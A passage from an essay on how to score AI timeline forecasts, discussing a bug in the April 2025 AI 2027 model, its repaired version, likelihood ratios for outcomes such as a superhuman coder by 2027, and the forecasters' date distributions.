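METR's estimate could easily look like a vindication of the old timelines model. A rough calculation shows why it isn't. With the April 2025 model's middle values, AI's own contribution would have multiplied the overall pace of progress by these amounts in November 2026:

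| | Superexponential growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Repaired formula | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Two of these combinations fit Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 about equally well: the program with the bug and exponential growth in time horizons, and the corrected formula with superexponential growth. If the second is closer to the truth, anyone who used the first would have got this number right only because two mistakes cancelled out. If Tadepalli is right that AI's contribution is only a little over 1.1, the corrected formula with exponential growth fits best.

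The reasons matter because the next prediction depends on them. The two combinations give the same result for November 2026 but different dates for the superhuman coder. The bug with exponential growth gives September 2028, and the repaired formula with superexponential growth gives mid-2027. One matching result therefore can't show which forecast to use after that.

If superhuman coders arrive in 2027, that will be some evidence for the forecast's overall conclusion, and perhaps for its authors' judgement about AI, but not for the formula, which will still contain the bug.

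A missed forecast doesn't prove that the sub-model was unsound. The replacement model could have handled every input correctly and still assigned only a 4% chance to an event that then happened. A government could also slow AI development, which the model wasn't built to predict. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people who gave its arrival a 60% chance will have lost some credibility, but not all of it.

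Zvi warned in *AI #194* (2026) that some people would treat such a miss as discrediting the worried forecasters. He compared them to Nate Silver, whose final forecast gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election when others were 99% sure that Hillary Clinton would win. Trump's win favoured Silver over the confident forecasters by 29 to one, whereas a Clinton win would have favoured them over Silver by only 99 to 71, or 1.4 to one. Forecasters who take an unlikely event seriously usually lose much less credibility when it doesn't happen than they gain when it does.

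### Scoring the original and the repaired version

A forecast, its corrected version and their sub-models should be scored separately. For AI 2027, the original model's 55%, the repaired model's 30% and the authors' personal probabilities should have separate entries for the same question. Each sub-model should be scored on the quantity it predicts, such as the time horizon or the research speed-up, so that a lucky result elsewhere in the model doesn't hide its errors.

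The repaired version should get credit only for questions that were still open when the authors published it. They finished the repairs in December 2025, so they already knew most of that year's results. Its fit to those results is a useful check of the code but doesn't count as a successful prediction. The original should keep its score on every question it addressed, including those the authors stopped tracking.

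A single outcome is weak evidence about which version is better. The original gave a 55% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and the repaired version gives 30%. If one arrives by then, the result favours the original by 1.8 to one. If not, it favours the repaired version by 1.6 to one. Even if the repaired probabilities are exactly right, it would take about two dozen independent questions like this one before the record typically favoured them by 20 to one. Running the formula backwards exposed the bug within a few months, much faster than waiting for the outcome would have.

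A forecast of a date should be scored on its whole probability distribution, because the median doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January and November 2027. Lifland gave the same chance to the period from June 2027 to January 2030. That is about 4% a month for Kokotajlo and 1.3% for Lifland, so an arrival in September 2027 would favour Kokotajlo by roughly three to one. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2032, Lifland will score better, since Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance to any date after April 2030.

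The April 2025 model, its repaired version and the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If that assumption fails, the remaining questions should go unscored for both versions of the model. Lifland and colleagues called in November for an urgent pause or slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. If governments or companies agree to one, nobody will find out directly whether the 2027 dates would have been right.
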